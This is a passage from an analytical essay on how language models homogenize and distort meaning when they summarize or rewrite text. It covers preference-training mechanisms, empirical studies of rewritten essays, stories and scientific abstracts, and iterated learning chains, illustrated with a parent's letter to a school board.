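q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(U(y) / β), where γ = 1 + a/β

Without a bonus, γ is 1. With any bonus at all, it is above 1, and training raises the original probabilities to that power.

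Suppose a model has three equally good ways to phrase a sentence, with pretrained probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because U is the same for all three, it drops out. If a equals β, then γ is 2, so the probabilities are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The rarest phrasing falls from one answer in ten to one in fifty, although no rater thought it was worse at the job.

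This matters for Ruth when the meaning depends on the wording. Suppose the pretrained model gives a probability of 0.6 to the summary about stress and 0.3 to the accurate one. With γ at 2, the bonus turns this ratio of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. The accurate summary becomes equally likely if its U is higher by about 1.4β, since exp(1.4) is about 4. Raters can therefore cancel the effect if they check the summaries against the letter, but if they only skim it, both summaries will look good to them and the effect will remain.

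Zhang and colleagues looked for the bonus in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and found that raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated bonus was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

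Part of this could be legitimate, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may well be more probable. In that case, the raters were rewarding quality. The size of the estimate doesn't carry over directly to the formula, since the researchers measured probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The test supports a bonus above zero but doesn't give us γ for any real model, including one summarizing a letter.

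### A penalty that favours majorities

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame the KL penalty instead. They argue that a model's output would become too uniform even if raters didn't prefer typical text.

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer A and 20 percent prefer B, and the pretrained model finds both equally likely. The standard reward model turns this split into a difference in score of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training then divides the difference by β, which in practice is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, and the model gives A 99.9999 percent of the time. In general,

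q(y) ∝ p(y) × s(y)^(1/β)

where s(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. A fifth of the raters preferred B, and it has practically disappeared.

The two explanations fit together better than the papers' emphasis suggests. The KL account explains how training can exaggerate any preference, and typicality bias explains why that preference would so often be for the familiar. If even a slim majority of raters, 55 percent, prefer the familiar summary, the formula with β at 0.1 gives it about 88 percent of the probability. Both formulas assume that training reaches the best possible compromise, so real models should be less extreme.

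Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards variety in the model's answers (their entropy), and the other keeps the answers close to those the pretrained model was likely to give. Ordinary training gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives variety its own weight, η, and the formula then raises each answer's share of the raters to the power 1/η. In the example above, A gets about 94 percent when η is 0.5 and 80 percent, exactly its share of the raters, when η is 1.

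They tested Soft Preference Learning by training versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, but high temperatures soon produce gibberish. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the temperature did on all nine combinations of measures they tried. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, it beat ordinary training by 10 percent. Ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems, though, and quality fell when η was too high. Some disagreement among raters is noise, and a model that reproduces it gets worse.

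Skipping the later stages of training would be a bad remedy because, although they may make a model's writing more typical, they also let it use its understanding of text. In the LALA benchmark, the pretrained-only version of DeepSeek V3 earned 2.7 percent of the marks and the fully trained version earned 40.5 percent. Different prompts and limits on answer length account for some of the gap, but a model that can't explain a passage when asked is unlikely to summarize Ruth well.

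### Asking for several answers

Most people can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, described in Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, the user asks the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each. The reasoning is that the most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is a particular joke, while the most likely reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied list.

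In creative writing, verbalized sampling made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, as measured by embedding distance. It recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with direct requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, and pairs of poems at 1.90 and 2.39.

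It is less clear that the probabilities matter. A plain request for five jokes already scored 2.93, so nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for more than one. For poems, the plain list scored only 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from verbalized sampling over a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, the plain prompt covered 89.8 percent of the possible answers, and the version with probabilities covered 84.3 percent. With a small Llama model, the version with probabilities was ahead by about one point.

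Forbidding the familiar answer can also fail, because the model may settle on a new favourite. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found this when they banned the names that models usually give to characters, such as Elara and Elias. The models settled on other names, and more of the names were invented ones. The researchers got more variety by having the model write the story with blanks for names, requesting several sets of names with probabilities, and keeping a running count that penalized names already used. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3 to 0.4 percent. Similarly, a model told not to mention stress when it summarizes letters about homework for the board may just write many summaries about family time instead.

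These methods all aim for variety, whereas a summary has to be faithful to its source. There are many good jokes about coffee, but Ruth holds one position, so at least four of five different accounts of it would be wrong. Variety helps here only if someone checks the accounts against the source. A clerk could ask for five readings of the letter, each with the sentences that support it, and compare them with the text. The right reading is then more likely to appear, but the clerk still has to recognize it, and doing this for 300 letters would take much of the time the summaries were meant to save.

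### Models that vary too much

Not all language models give uniform answers, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the similarity among a model's answers to one prompt with the similarity among people's answers, expressed as a ratio. At a ratio of 1, the model's answers are as varied as people's. At 2, the model has half as many effective choices, and below 1 its answers are more varied than people's.

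On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models the researchers tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their answers were less varied than people's. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. When the researchers trained the models further on enough real human answers, ratios both above and below 1 moved toward 1. They also proved that as a model's probabilities approach those of its target, its variety must approach the target's too, and that with limited data the model can be either more or less varied than the target.

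This counts against the idea that any model trained on human text must be blander than the people who wrote it. It is weaker evidence against typicality bias, because the further training used examples of human answers rather than raters' preferences, and more examples don't remove a bias in what raters like. The result also concerns only how varied a model's answers are, so a model could match the variety of 300 letter writers and still attribute the wrong view to Ruth.

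### New mathematics and old defaults

Language models have started to produce very unfamiliar ideas, which may make it seem odd to worry that they fall back on familiar ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. In December a Claude model settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem by constructing a counterexample, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

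These results rule out the simplest version of the worry, that a model can only recombine standard ideas in standard ways. They also make it implausible that the strongest models can't follow Ruth. A long proof requires keeping track of unusual definitions and noticing small differences between statements, which is harder than seeing that a letter about marking isn't about stress. It is better to think of the pull as what a model does by default, unless the task leads it to do otherwise.

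But an open problem puts strong pressure on a model to move away from familiar methods. Those methods have already failed, and a proof checker rejects anything that doesn't work, so a model can't solve the problem by returning the standard argument. A summary of Ruth's letter has no such check if the board member who reads it hasn't seen the letter. Inventing an idea is also a different task from preserving someone else's, and an inventive model might strengthen Ruth's argument instead of reporting it.

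If the pull is a default, it should vary between models and respond to instructions, and there is some evidence of both. In the riddle experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while every other model kept looking for tricks in more than a third of them. Kaliutau's model judge became far stricter once its instructions listed what to check. In the experiment with false facts, models that had followed the supplied sentence nearly every time did so in 6 to 71 percent of cases when Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge.

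A board member could therefore ask the model what Ruth proposes, what reason she gives, and where she differs from most critics of homework. The last question is the most useful, because repeating the usual complaint would not answer it. But if a parent's letter really does make the usual complaint about stress, the model might invent a difference.

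## What one rewrite or summary changes

Step 1 of the argument is that a single restatement shifts meaning toward the model's default. Researchers have tested this on student essays, personal stories and scientific papers, and nearly always found that the text shifted in a consistent direction. It is harder to tell whether the meaning changed or only the style, and Ruth would care much more about the meaning.

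### Essays on self-driving cars

Abdulhai and colleagues took student essays from an older study of revision. Each student in that study drafted an opinion piece for a local newspaper, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on everything from word choice to evidence, and the student then wrote a second draft. These second drafts show how people use such comments without a model's help. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with five instructions that ranged from revising for grammar to expanding the ideas.

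The models' larger shifts in a common direction moved the essays toward a kind of essay that models write, rather than toward the average student's opinion piece. GPT-5 mini's versions ended up in a region of the embedding map where no student's essay had been, before or after revision.

The models also replaced far more words than the students did. The researchers compared word frequencies before and after revision, using a measure that is 0 when the frequencies are identical. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Even Claude Haiku, which made the mildest changes of the three models, averaged 0.48 on its general revisions.

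The minimal-edits condition can't support the paper's most striking claim, that large changes persist even when models are told to make minimal edits. Its prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which limits the length but not the number of changes. Under this prompt, the models' average word-replacement scores were 0.57 to 0.62, higher than Claude's average when it could rewrite freely.

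The grammar instruction is a fairer test, but its results depended heavily on whether the model also received the expert's comments. Without them, the average embedding shift was 0.010 to 0.013, depending on the model. With them, it was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments often asked for better claims and evidence, which conflicted with the instruction to fix the grammar. On a second embedding measure, the grammar instruction moved essays by about 0.04 to 0.05 for these two models, while the "minimal" prompt moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. A plain request to correct grammar seems to change a text much less than a request to rewrite it. However, some conclusions can be reversed even when the average shift is small, because adding or removing a "not" barely changes an embedding.

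Some changes clearly affected meaning. One student concluded that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help" and kept that sentence in the second draft. In GPT-5 mini's "minimal" version, the cars "present serious trade-offs". Its grammar version kept the claim that they were a hindrance but limited it to "the near term", and added a recommendation to continue careful testing. The student had wanted to spend the effort on better ordinary cars and better drivers instead. The new position, that the technology is promising but needs caution, is very common.

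Abdulhai and colleagues write that the edits moved essays toward support for self-driving cars. They give examples but don't count how many essays changed position, and the examples don't all fit one pattern. The skeptic's essay became more moderate. Another student's paragraph set out both sides' arguments before siding with the cars, and GPT-5 mini rewrote it to favour them from the first sentence. To test whether the edits pull essays toward one position, readers would have to place all 86 essays on a scale before and after the edit, without knowing which version they were reading.

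How much the students revised isn't an ideal standard for judging the models either. Students may have revised little because revising is tiring, and a model that does more of what the expert asked hasn't necessarily distorted anything. The shared direction of the models' changes is better evidence of distortion than their size.

### People who let a model write for them

In the same paper, 100 American adults each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 generated less than 40 percent of their text with it, according to their own estimates and the chat logs. The rest relied on it heavily. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or taking neither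 side.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30 percent would rise to about 51 percent.

However, people chose how heavily to use the model. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be happier to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The randomized comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without, and the paper doesn't report essay positions for that comparison. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without a model, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about half as large, around 34 percent. If undecided people were more likely to become heavy users, the light users would be neutral less often than the people without a model, and the increase would be smaller still.

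Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their real opinions. But the questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, not about money and happiness, so there is no record of earlier opinions to compare with the essays. In one chat log, a participant asked for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once basic needs are met. The participant then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness, and the model wrote it as instructed. Without a record of the participant's earlier opinion, it is unclear whether they already believed this or picked it up from the list a minute earlier.

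The paper's third part concerns peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. A detection program nevertheless classified 21 percent of about 75,000 reviews as model-generated. The researchers selected roughly 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind. The model-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's abstract says the gap is a full point, which these averages contradict.)

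The two kinds of review also mentioned some strengths and weaknesses at different rates. The researchers used another model to list up to three of each per review. Lack of clarity filled 4.6 percent of the weakness slots for human reviews and 1.9 percent for model-generated ones. Reproducibility was 136 percent more common as a strength in the model-generated reviews, but it was rare in both, filling 1.5 percent of the strength slots compared with 0.6 percent for human reviews.

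Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who break the rules may be less careful or more generous than others. It is also unclear what these reviewers thought before they used a chatbot, or whether they gave it any notes. The reviews are therefore good evidence that models judge papers by somewhat different criteria, but much weaker evidence that a model changed what a reviewer meant to say.

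### Personal stories in a more formal voice

The essay experiment used small models that are no longer recent. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026 on 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts, written memories and transcripts of oral histories. The stories averaged 244 words. Each model rewrote each story once under each of three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another simply to rewrite it, and the third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

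Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent. Vocabulary became more varied, commas increased by two thirds, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. Asking for a rewrite without mentioning improvement gave almost the same result. The average change differed by model, at 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

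The stories also became more alike. With Claude, the variance fell in 45 of 58 features, by a median of 26 percent. In the one-step model, the variance of the restatements is w² times the variance of the originals. If rewriting adds no random variation, a 26 percent fall corresponds to a w of about 0.86 (the square root of 0.74). On this reading, Claude kept most of the stylistic differences between the stories while moving nearly all the stories toward formal prose. Either a default far from the originals or a one-way push would have this effect.

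A common shift of this size is enough to make most rewrites hard to trace to their originals. A program that tried to match them by style was correct for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's. Guessing would be correct for 0.3 percent.

Formal and informal texts moving toward each other would be better evidence of a pull. The paper reports that contractions became rarer in the oral histories and slightly more common in the written memories, which were already formal. But the effect size it gives for the written memories is a small decrease, so contractions are only weak evidence of movement from both sides.

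Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites changed mostly style rather than meaning, because the embedding similarity between a story and its rewrite averaged 0.84 to 0.90, while random pairs of stories scored 0.22. This shows that the models told recognizably the same stories, but it can't rule out smaller changes of meaning, because embedding distance is a poor test of fidelity.

Another of his results does suggest a change in meaning. Connectives such as "because" and "as a result" became less common, while abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common. Narrators explained less and reflected more, which resembles how Bartlett's participants retold arguments. This was only the average change, though, and at least one story went the other way. In the original, a couple break up, agreeing that they have a recurring problem they are too immature to solve. GPT-5.4's version adds a "because"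 that makes the problem the explicit reason for the breakup.

### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often leave traces of their first, and researchers can train or prompt a model to recognize these traces. If rewriting makes writers harder to tell apart, it should weaken them. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, using 450 short essays by learners of English, 50 from each of nine language backgrounds. GPT-4o identified the writer's native language in 88.9 percent of the originals.

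Accuracy was still 85.1 percent after human experts corrected only the errors in the essays, and 84.2 percent after a specialized program made minimal corrections, so mistakes were not the main clue. Accuracy fell to 64.9 percent when GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar with no limit on how much it could change, and to 28.7 percent when it was told to paraphrase the essays while preserving their meaning and tone.

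In one of the essays, a Hindi speaker kept introducing statements with "As we know", which fits a pattern that linguists have described in Indian English. The phrase is not an error, and GPT-4o mini's grammar correction kept it, but it appeared less often in the paraphrase. By the usual automatic measure, the paraphrases preserved the essays' meaning, scoring 0.85 for similarity to the experts' corrected versions. Yet the paraphrase of this essay changed a sentence about ways to learn English into a slightly more general one about ways for learners to "improve their skills".

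Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied more skilled writers, using 1,200 abstracts in computational linguistics. Their best classifier correctly identified the writer's language group, out of eight that included British and American English, for 73 percent of abstracts from before 2016, 65 percent from 2016 to 2022, and 63 percent from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before chatbots were in wide use, while machine translation was improving, and the later drop was not statistically significant.

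Rewriting had a much larger effect. When three language models rewrote the oldest abstracts, the accuracy of two classifiers fell from about 72 percent to between 38 and 57 percent. Utami and Sasano call this an upper bound on the effect of current writing habits, because many researchers don't use a model and others use it for only a few sentences. They inferred native languages from authors' names and workplaces, which must have produced some wrong labels.

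The results for British English look most like a pull toward a prototype. After GPT-4o rewrote the pre-2016 abstracts, one classifier identified only 11 percent of the British ones as British, down from 56 percent, while its recognition of American ones rose from 70 to 77 percent. This shift toward the most common variety of English need not change any claims. An author may even want it, since a researcher who worries that reviewers will look down on her English may use a model to remove traces of her first language.

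### Limits that summaries leave out

Summaries of research are a better test of meaning, because a scientific conclusion depends on its limits. A trial might show that a drug worked better than a placebo for certain patients, at a certain dose, over six months. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined whether models keep such limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles.

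A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective"; used the present tense, which suggests that the result holds beyond the people in the study; or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide had improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom were taking other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

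Some changes that count are much smaller than this. Where one abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, DeepSeek's summary said "is associated". Many readers would see no difference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad conclusions are often justified. They measured whether each summary went further than its source, and did not judge whether the evidence supported its conclusion.

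Models differed widely in how often their summaries drew broad conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. After a simple request for a summary, that number rose to 89 with Llama 3.3, 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 46 with DeepSeek and 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For none of the three Claude models did the summaries differ significantly from the originals. Several of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

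The researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles. The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, but odds are not probabilities. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, this ratio would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

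People broaden findings too, as a news story about the study shows. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts covered only the 600 summaries of full articles, and Llama wrote none of those. Experts who write for doctors are unusually careful, so the models might have looked better in a comparison with journalists or press offices.

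Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the last tests in March 2025, so their ranking of companies may be out of date. But in the 2026 experiment by Belem and colleagues, most models still made hesitant findings sound more certain. Published abstracts have changed in a similar way. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine learning papers, hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8 percent after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed level. This is consistent with models removing hedges, but the figures do not show which authors used a model, and the field changed in other ways over the same period.

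### Broad conclusions and familiar ones

When a model drops a limit or a hedge, it may just tend to state everything broadly, which would make Ruth sound too sure of herself. Or it may be pulling the finding toward the familiar by replacing it with the standard view of the subject, which would attribute someone else's argument to her.

The counts for two older models show how hard it is to tell a pull from a push here. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a broad conclusion and 92 did not. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of the 92 (45 percent) and narrowed 8 of the 108 (7 percent). Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so its errors were roughly balanced.

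A pull toward a default that is usually broad could produce GPT-4 Turbo's error rates, though they look like the result of a one-way push toward broader conclusions. Suppose the model keeps the original's scope 48 percent of the time and otherwise uses its default, which is broad 86 percent of the time. It would then broaden 0.52 × 0.86, or 45 percent, of the limited conclusions and narrow 0.52 × 0.14, or 7 percent, of the broad ones. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher could have the model write conclusions on the same topics without seeing the abstracts and count how many are broad.

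A pull toward broad wording, if there is one, may leave an unusual finding intact. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee had not caused significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to the present tense, writing that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The new claim is broader, but it is also further from the common belief that coffee makes the heart flutter. A model that was replacing findings with familiar ones would more likely have weakened the result. This is only one example, but it is typical of what the study measured, since tense and missing numbers are little help in judging whether a claim is familiar.

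Familiarity could still play a part. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models overuse unqualified statements because they overestimate how credible such statements are. When DeepSeek-V3.1 explained its ratings, it often cited established knowledge or scientific consensus. A model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong, but if these explanations reflect how DeepSeek-V3.1 judges claims, it might drop qualifications more readily from findings that agree with the consensus than from surprising ones. Testing this would require pairs of abstracts with equally strong evidence, one reporting an expected result and the other a surprising one.

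Peters and Chin-Yee propose a simpler cause, which is that raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers. Preference training would then reward a model for leaving out qualifications. This resembles typicality bias, except that raters would favour confidence rather than familiarity.

Suppose Ruth writes that in her own classes, parents' help often hid what children had not learned. If a summary says that parents' help hides what children have not learned, it makes her claim too broad, but the board still learns her reason for ending marking. Of the evidence on single restatements, the summaries show most clearly that models change meaning in a consistent direction, but they don't show that models replace an unusual argument with a common one. The edited essay about self-driving cars comes closer to showing that, but it is a single case.

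### Instructions that keep changes small

In van Nuenen's experiment, asking models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by 32 percent, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. The instruction limited what models added more than what they removed. The increases in emotional words and word length shrank by more than half, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10 to 15 percent, and the models still removed words like "because".

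Asking a model to preserve the writer's voice can also backfire. One narrator wrote plainly about messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Claude, given this instruction, added the sentence "Something inside me shifted" and a lot of quiet reflection, apparently treating "voice" as a request for more expressive writing. Van Nuenen chose this case because it was extreme.

When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models a general instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Across the 100 medical abstracts, the count of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature to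 0, so that the model nearly always picks its most probable word, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. The researchers also suggest that developers have their systems request summaries in the past tense, which would address one way of broadening a claim.

A narrower task seems to help more than a general warning. In Uluslu and colleagues' experiment, a specialized correction program preserved nearly as many traces of the writer's native language as human experts did, but an ordinary chatbot model given an open-ended request to fix the grammar did not. In Abdulhai and colleagues' user study, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays that resembled those of people who worked without a model. They had chosen to use it that way, so the resemblance may be partly due to how they differed from other users.

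*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that models tend to scatter connected changes across a text and alter its meaning, while human editors keep each change self-contained. The researchers therefore trained a model to suggest separate changes to individual sentences. They rewarded edits that stayed close to the original meaning, read fluently and made the argument more suitable for a discussion. After several rounds of editing, the results were almost as suitable as a full rewrite.

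With such a tool, Ruth could accept a correction to her punctuation and reject a change from "marking" to "assigning". This protects her only while she is using the model herself. When the board's clerk asks a model to summarize her letter, Ruth has no list of changes to approve, and the clerk would have to go back to the letter to see what the summary changed.

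## What iterated learning theory predicts

If the clerk gives a second model only the summary of Ruth's letter, and gives a third model only the second model's version, the errors could build up, cancel out or stop after the first step. Step 2 of the argument is that they build up. Iterated learning theory, which describes what happens when each learner learns from the output of an earlier one, gives an exact answer for an idealized kind of learner.

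In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) wanted to know why the world's languages have so much in common. In their model, each learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and produces sentences for the next learner. The mathematics works for any kind of hypothesis, so we can replace the language with an idea and the sentences with a message.

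The learners update their beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(idea | message) = P(message | idea) × P(idea) / P(message)

P(idea) is the prior, P(message | idea) is the probability that someone with that idea would write that message, and P(message) is the overall probability of the message. The result is the posterior, the probability of the idea after the learner has read the message. Each learner then adopts an idea at random, with probability equal to its posterior, so an idea with a posterior of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of being adopted.

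Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners share a prior and choose in this way, the probability that a learner far down the chain holds an idea equals that idea's prior probability, whatever the first message was.

### Ruth's idea in a chain

Suppose there are only two ideas about homework. The familiar complaint about stress has a prior of 0.9, and Ruth's point about marking has a prior of 0.1. Each message contains the writer's actual idea with a probability of 90 percent, and the other idea otherwise.

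A learner who receives the message "marking" has two possible explanations. Either the writer held Ruth's idea and stated it correctly, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or the writer held the familiar idea and made a slip, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These are equally likely, so the posterior probability of Ruth's idea is 0.5. After the message "stress", it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012.

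If the first person in the chain holds Ruth's idea, the next learner therefore holds it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.012, or about 0.45. If the first person holds the familiar idea, the next learner switches to Ruth's with a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.012, or about 0.06. Repeating the calculation gives the probability of Ruth's idea at later steps:

| Steps | Chain that starts with Ruth's idea | Chain that starts with the familiar idea |
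|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Many | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each step keeps about 39 percent of the remaining distance from 0.10. This is the one-step model with m = 0.10 and w = 0.39, applied to a probability instead of minutes of homework.

The unusual idea survives at its prior rate, so about 10 of 100 long chains will contain it at any time. But a chain that began with Ruth's letter is eventually no more likely to contain her idea than one that began with a complaint about stress. A board that read only the ends of 300 such chains would still find some objections to marking, but it couldn't tell who had made them.

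### Why the starting point stops mattering

The ideas in the chain form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. It settles at the prior because switches between the ideas balance there. If 100 chains match the prior, 90 have the familiar idea and 10 have Ruth's. At the next step, about 6.1 percent of the 90 (5.5 chains) switch to Ruth's idea and about 55 percent of the 10 (also 5.5) switch away from it, so the totals stay the same.

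The general proof takes one line, in which Σ means adding up over all possible messages:

Σ P(idea | message) × P(message) = Σ P(message | idea) × P(idea) = P(idea)

The left side is the probability that the next learner adopts the idea, if the current learners' ideas match the prior. The first equality follows from Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all the messages an idea could produce add up to 1. So once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there.

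A chain that starts elsewhere will reach the prior if it can eventually get from any idea to any other and doesn't cycle between them on a fixed schedule. Griffiths and Kalish's intuitive explanation is that the original message is a single piece of information, while the prior influences the outcome at every step.

If every message were unmistakable, no learner would change ideas, and Ruth's would last forever. If messages are nearly unmistakable, the chain still converges to the prior, but slowly. When messages are right 99 percent of the time, Ruth's idea has a probability of about 0.75 after three steps and 0.40 after ten. For the school board, how quickly the chain approaches the prior matters more than where it ends, because the board's chain might contain only three models.

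Giving each learner more evidence also slows the drift. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that increasing the evidence slightly and steadily from each learner to the next can prevent it altogether. Repeated summarizing usually gives each learner less evidence than the one before, because each version is shorter than the last.

### A test on people

People don't calculate posteriors, so the theorem might not apply to them. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2007 experiment by Kalish and others as evidence that it does. In it, 288 psychology students learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. Each student saw 50 examples of widths paired with heights, then predicted heights without feedback. These predictions became the next student's examples, though the students didn't know this.

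The experiment used 32 chains of nine students. In some, the first student learned that wider bars are taller. In others, the relationship was reversed, U-shaped or random. Earlier research had found that people expect "wider means taller", so the researchers, unlike Bartlett with his folk tales, knew roughly what the prior was. In 28 of the 32 chains, the students ended up with "wider means taller", usually within a few steps.

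Three of the other chains ended with the opposite rule, and one never settled. Guo and colleagues describe the students as converging from any starting point, but the exceptions also fit the theorem. If people give the opposite rule a small prior probability, a few chains should be on that rule at any given time. However, two of the three chains that ended with the opposite rule had also started with it, and may not have had time to move away from it.

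### Learners who pick the likeliest idea

Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners who always adopt the idea with the highest posterior instead of choosing at random. With this change, the outcome depends on how clear the messages are.

In the example above, the message "marking" makes the two ideas equally likely. If messages are right 80 percent of the time, the familiar idea is still likelier after that message, so Ruth's idea disappears at the first step and never returns. If they are right 95 percent of the time, the learner believes every message, the prior has no effect, and each idea ends up in half of the chains. Picking the likeliest idea can therefore help an unusual one.

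Always choosing the more probable idea usually hurts the unusual one when some messages fit both, because the learner then chooses the familiar idea every time. Suppose half of the messages are ambiguous and the rest are right 95 percent of the time. The familiar idea ends up with about 95 percent of the chains, whether its prior is 0.9 or only 0.6. If learners instead chose at random in proportion to each idea's probability, a prior of 0.6 would give the familiar idea 60 percent of the chains.

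Ruth's letter is partly ambiguous because much of it could have come from an ordinary critic of homework. A language model that summarizes it probably falls between the two kinds of learner. It samples its words, but preference training can make its most likely answers even more likely. Ruth's idea would end up with about 4 percent of the chains instead of 10 if half of the messages were ambiguous and the learners in the first example squared their posteriors and rescaled them, as a γ of 2 did to the three phrasings of a sentence. This is a calculation from the theory, and nobody has measured it in chains of summaries.

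### Learners with more than one source

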